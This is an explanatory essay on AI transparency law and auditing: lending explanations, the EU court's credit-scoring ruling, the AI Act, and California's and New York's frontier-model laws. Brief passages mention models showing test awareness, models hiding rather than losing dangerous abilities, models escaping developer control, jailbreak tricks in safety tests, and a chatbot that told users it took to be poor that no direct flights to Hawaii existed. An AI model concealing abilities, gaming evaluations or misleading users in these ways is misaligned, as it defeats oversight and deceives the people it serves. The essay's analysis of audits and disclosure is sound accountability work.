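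*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) considers letting applicants ask for several explanations and decide for themselves what to explore. Alice could then ask whether she would have got the loan as a man. If the answer were yes, Bob would have to lie to hide it. But applicants need to know what to ask. The paper compares them to someone with a headache who knows everything about their lifestyle but not which parts are relevant. Each extra answer also makes the model easier to copy.

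### Readable models and outside audits

If the bank used a points card that applicants could read, it would have no separate explanation to manipulate. Alice could see whether the card gave points for being a man. Bordt and colleagues expected readable models to be harder to abuse, but knew of no research that had tested this where interests conflict. A bank could still include an input that seems neutral but stands in for sex or race, and the card alone would not reveal that.

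A bank that commits to a simple type of model limits what it can claim, even if it doesn't publish the card. Suppose applicants compare their letters and find that the bank told women they should have earned more and men they should have earned less. A linear model couldn't produce both pieces of advice unless it had an input that combined sex and income, so Hinns and colleagues would conclude that the bank had misdescribed its model or its method.

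Bordt and colleagues think that an outside examiner should ignore the company's explanations. To check whether the explanations reflect the model at all, the examiner must be able to query it, and an examiner who can query it can test it for discrimination directly, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women on a set of applications the examiner has chosen.

*XAudit* (2022), a theoretical study, by contrast finds counterfactuals extremely helpful to auditors. The two positions are compatible if the company computes its counterfactuals honestly, since each counterfactual then gives the auditor more information than a yes-or-no decision. An auditor who can't be sure the counterfactuals are honest would do better to start with the decisions.

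How much an audit can establish depends on the access the law gives the auditor. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a company can quietly choose a self-serving model from many equally accurate ones, and that auditors can detect this only if they have the code, the data and a search plan registered in advance. An audit also describes how a model treats groups of people, so it can't show why the bank refused Alice. But if an auditor published a finding that sex affected some of the bank's decisions, Alice would know to ask whether it affected hers.

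## What must be revealed by law, and who may see more than the public?

Bob could keep quiet about the effect of Alice's sex because nobody in the example had the power to make him answer. Lenders in the European Union have less freedom because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to information about automated decisions that significantly affect them, and courts enforce it. Newer laws in the EU and some American states also require the makers of the largest AI models to publish documents about them. But these laws let companies withhold a good deal from the public, and much of the most revealing information goes only to officials.

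### A refused phone contract

The leading case on explanations began in Austria, when a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month mobile contract. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company refused because her credit standing was insufficient. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which specialises in such assessments.

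The GDPR entitled the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved", as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Computer says no*. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had neither given her this information nor sufficiently justified withholding it. The judgment was final, but the court had not specified what the firm had to do in practice. Vienna's city council had to enforce it, according to Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*. The customer went back to court over the enforcement, and that court asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

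The Court ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is merely plausible. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because it would be neither concise nor intelligible. The Court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which is roughly a counterfactual explanation.

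If the company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the competent authority or court. The authority or court, rather than the company, then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. A member state can't have a law that normally denies access when a trade secret is at stake.

Under the ruling, the firm could probably still choose which of several true changes to mention, which is the kind of selective explanation that worried Bordt and colleagues. It has less room to manipulate the list of data it used. Enforcing the right also takes persistence, since this customer had to return to court after winning a final judgment.

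Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier ruling about the SCHUFA credit score, under which a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. This mostly prevents a scoring firm from arguing that it only supplies a number and that the phone company makes the decision. But if a loan officer treats the score as one piece of evidence among several, the GDPR right may not apply.

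### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, partly fills that gap. Its *Article 86* lets people affected by a decision that a deployer based on a high-risk AI system's output ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human makes the final choice.

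*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively, but the article's wording doesn't guarantee that. The article also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that it will remain secondary to the GDPR. The right seems most useful to applicants whose loan officer actually exercised some judgment.

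It's doubtful whether they can use it yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and that only one standard had come out.

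Article 86 wasn't postponed. Going by the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed, so a bank could argue that no system falls under Article 86 until those rules apply.

The Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that installs a lending model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design might never have to give applicants an explanation under Article 86. Applicants would still have any rights the GDPR gives them.

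Two other articles deal with general information about a system. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, developers of high-risk systems must give deployers instructions that state how accurate the system is, what could reduce its accuracy and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. These instructions are close to a model card, but they go to the bank, not the applicant. Article 13 also starts to apply to lending models in December 2027.

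The European Commission's *Article 50* requires disclosure to the wider public, and most of it has applied since August 2026. Developers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on generated text, images, audio and video, though systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

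The pregnant patient knew she was opening a chatbot, so she learns nothing new from the disclosures Article 50 requires. The article doesn't require anyone to tell her how often the chatbot is wrong about headaches.

### What the makers of the largest models must publish

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. These rules have applied since August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* reports that enforcement began in August 2026. The European Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

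California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York Law Journal (2025) reports that the governor agreed to sign it only if legislators cut it back to roughly what California requires.

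| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A summary of the training content | A safety framework and a report on each new model | A safety framework |
| What officials get | Technical documentation and access to the model, on request; reports of serious incidents with the riskiest models | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Incident reports within 72 hours |

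California's law requires fairly modest public disclosure. According to the law firm ZwillGen, every frontier developer must publish a new model's intended uses, languages and restrictions, among other things. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and whether outside evaluators took part. A system card can satisfy all of these requirements, so companies that already published detailed cards may not have had to reveal much more.

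New York's law also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains. Users learn very little from a published promise that a company is free to break. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the department also has broad enforcement powers.

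California lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York rewrote its act to match California's, so developers there will presumably rely on the same grounds.

The EU has less need for redactions, because most of the documents it requires never reach the public. Officials who receive them must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where needed to address systemic risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken their protections or reveal sensitive commercial information.

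### Could Washington override the states?

The American rules may not last in this form. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department could challenge it. The order doesn't cancel state laws by itself, because that takes a court or an act of Congress.

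Members of Congress have drafted two possible replacements. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June 2026 proposal that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the proposal's sponsors were Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

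The other draft goes further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, and any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies Illinois as the third state with a law on frontier models. It supports mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

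A federal law wouldn't necessarily leave the public with less information. The House draft would replace one disclosure duty with another, and a single national standard might be easier for users to understand. But if Congress overrode the state laws and adopted a weaker standard, users would lose documents they have only begun to receive.

### Why developers withhold some test results

Public safety is the most unusual of California's grounds for redaction, because it is based on the risk that true information about a model could help someone do harm. Suppose a developer tests whether its model could help a beginner produce a dangerous virus. The full record of the test includes the questions, the model's answers, the tricks used to get past its safeguards, and a score. The answers might work as instructions, and the tricks would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model. The score is much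 less dangerous, though it could still help someone choose which model to misuse.

So developers have a good reason to withhold some of the record. But readers can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contained dangerous instructions or something embarrassing, such as that the developer's safeguards failed half the time or that it ran the test too late to fix anything. "Public safety" is an especially convenient excuse because the developer can say that the supporting evidence is too dangerous to show. Decision-makers who want to hide their rules can similarly misuse the worry that people will game them.

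It is usually best to publish only part of the record. A developer can publish the score, who ran the test, how much time and access the testers had, and what they concluded, while withholding the questions, answers and tricks. Readers then see an embarrassing result without learning how to reproduce the danger. This doesn't work for every hazard. If a model has found a flaw in widely used software, even a vague description might tell attackers where to look, so the developer should wait until somebody has fixed the flaw before disclosing it.

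California's requirement to describe each redaction helps, since a developer that blacks out a score has to give some reason for it. However, the developer makes the redactions itself, and no official has to approve them. Dun & Bradstreet had to hand over its disputed material for someone else to weigh, whereas an AI developer in California only has to keep its material on file unless someone with legal power asks for it.

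An independent check would require reviewers who understand both the science and the security risks, and it would create extra copies of dangerous results that could leak. The effort and risk seem justified for a handful of results about the most dangerous abilities, but probably not for every redaction in a 200-page card.

### Letting auditors see inside

An outside auditor could do some of this checking, if the developer allows enough access. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors shouldn't have to rely on a model's outputs alone. They distinguish three kinds of access:

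- With black-box access, auditors can send the model inputs and read its outputs.
- With white-box access, they can also examine its weights and activations, and retrain it.
- With outside-the-box access, they can see material about the model, such as its training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

Black-box testing can miss rare dangerous answers. If one prompt in 100,000 triggers a dangerous answer, an auditor who tries 10,000 random prompts has only about a 10% chance of finding one, since 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095. An auditor who chooses prompts cleverly would do better, but still has to guess where to look. An auditor with access to the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards the dangerous answer. Briefly retraining the model can also show whether its developer removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model not to display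 it.

Some facts can't be learned from a model's outputs, such as the racial differences that Tripathy and Buckmann found inside Gemma 3, or the signs of test awareness that Anthropic found in Claude's activations.

Information about how the company built and tested the model can help auditors decide where to start, for example with a weakness that the developer's own staff found last month. Casper and colleagues also want audit reports to state what access the auditors had, because finding no problem after a week of sending prompts is much weaker evidence than finding none after a month with access to the weights.

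Giving auditors access to a model's weights could lead to a leak. Casper and colleagues suggest remote tools that let auditors run analyses without downloading the model, secure rooms on the company's premises, and contracts with penalties for disclosure. These arrangements reduce the risk but don't remove it. They also don't address the incentive to be lenient that an auditor has when the developer selects and pays them.

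New York and California both left third-party audits out of their final laws. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original New York bill would have made large developers hire outside auditors and send yearly reports to the attorney general. California's working group on AI policy had also recommended third-party audits. A developer in California must say whether outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it can comply by saying that none did.

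The EU comes closer to what Casper and colleagues want. The Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, appoint independent experts to do the work, and fine a developer that refuses. These powers became enforceable only in August 2026, so it's too early to judge how the Commission will use them.

### Researchers and cryptographic proofs

Officials and auditors mostly look for what they have been told to look for. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot denied that direct flights to Hawaii existed when it took the user to be poor, and nobody would have had to check for that under a law on catastrophic risk. This is a reason to give independent researchers access as well.

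The EU already does so for very large online platforms. Under its Digital Services Act, researchers vetted by a regulator can request platform data to study certain risks to society. The AI Act gives researchers no comparable right to examine a closed model, so they depend on open weights or on developers' voluntary programmes. A developer that chooses its own researchers can exclude critics or insist on approving what the researchers publish. A public body could vet researchers instead, checking only for competence, security and conflicts of interest.

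Cryptography might let people verify some facts about a model without seeing it. The method that Yadav and colleagues built for explanations could also help with a common weakness of audits, which is that a company can show auditors one model and use another:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to one set of weights.
2. An auditor examines that model in private and publishes the findings along with the commitment.
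3. The bank attaches a proof to every decision, showing that the committed model produced it.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof against the commitment in the audit report.

The applicant never sees the model that rejected him, but he knows it is the one the auditor examined. He still has to trust the auditor's judgment. The proof would also be valid if the bank ran the model correctly on false income data. Proofs require more computation as models grow, so for now this method suits a bank's lending model better than a large chatbot.

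### What users gain from information they never see

Much of this access excludes users. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include several big AI companies, warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that voluntary commitments and recent laws are "increasingly focused on disclosing information behind closed doors". The report covers 13 developers and draws on more than 150 documents. It divides four broad practices into 19 activities and assesses progress on each (Smith, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026).

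It found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Developers report child sexual abuse material, but the extent of other misuse remains unknown. The leading companies had made moderate progress on reporting incidents and violations of their policies, and the rest had made only limited progress. Developers also put more effort into collecting feedback about security risks than about broader safety concerns.

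The new laws have also forced some companies to publish safety frameworks for the first time, so "drift" may be slightly too strong a word for their effect. Public and private disclosure can grow together, but the low scores in the 2025 Transparency Index give little reason to think that the public kind is keeping up.

California's incident reports are an example of how private the new channels can be. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the state's public records law doesn't cover them, so a journalist can't demand to see one. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and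 national security.

There is a decent argument for this secrecy. A company will probably describe its mistakes more frankly to an official than to the newspapers, and a detailed report of a break-in could help the next intruder. The preamble to SB 53, quoted in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), presents the reports as a way for the government to monitor and respond to threats. Partnership on AI also found that sharing security incidents, privately or publicly, speeds up the detection of threats. The public can benefit from these reports without reading them, as it does from aircraft inspections.

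But passengers benefit only because inspectors know what to look for and can ground the plane. California's emergency office receives the incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't let it take a model off the market. New York's department will be able to make and enforce rules, and that authority may matter more than exactly what its reports contain.

The reports also have to cover the right problems. California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers catastrophic risks, stolen weights and models that escape their developers' control. A chatbot that often misses the warning signs of preeclampsia wouldn't obviously qualify, however many patients it misled. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes serious harm to a person's health, but someone would first have to notice that the chatbot's advice had contributed to the harm.

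Private reports also can't help with choices that only the user can make. The patient has to decide tonight whether to trust the chatbot or call her midwife. A report telling an official in Brussels that the chatbot does badly on headaches in pregnancy helps her only if the official makes the developer fix the problem or warn people. The developer could tell her directly in one sentence, which would be unlikely to help an attacker or a competitor.

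The public also needs a way to know whether officials act on the information they receive. From 2027, California's emergency office must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Even a count of those incidents would let people ask what the state had done about them.
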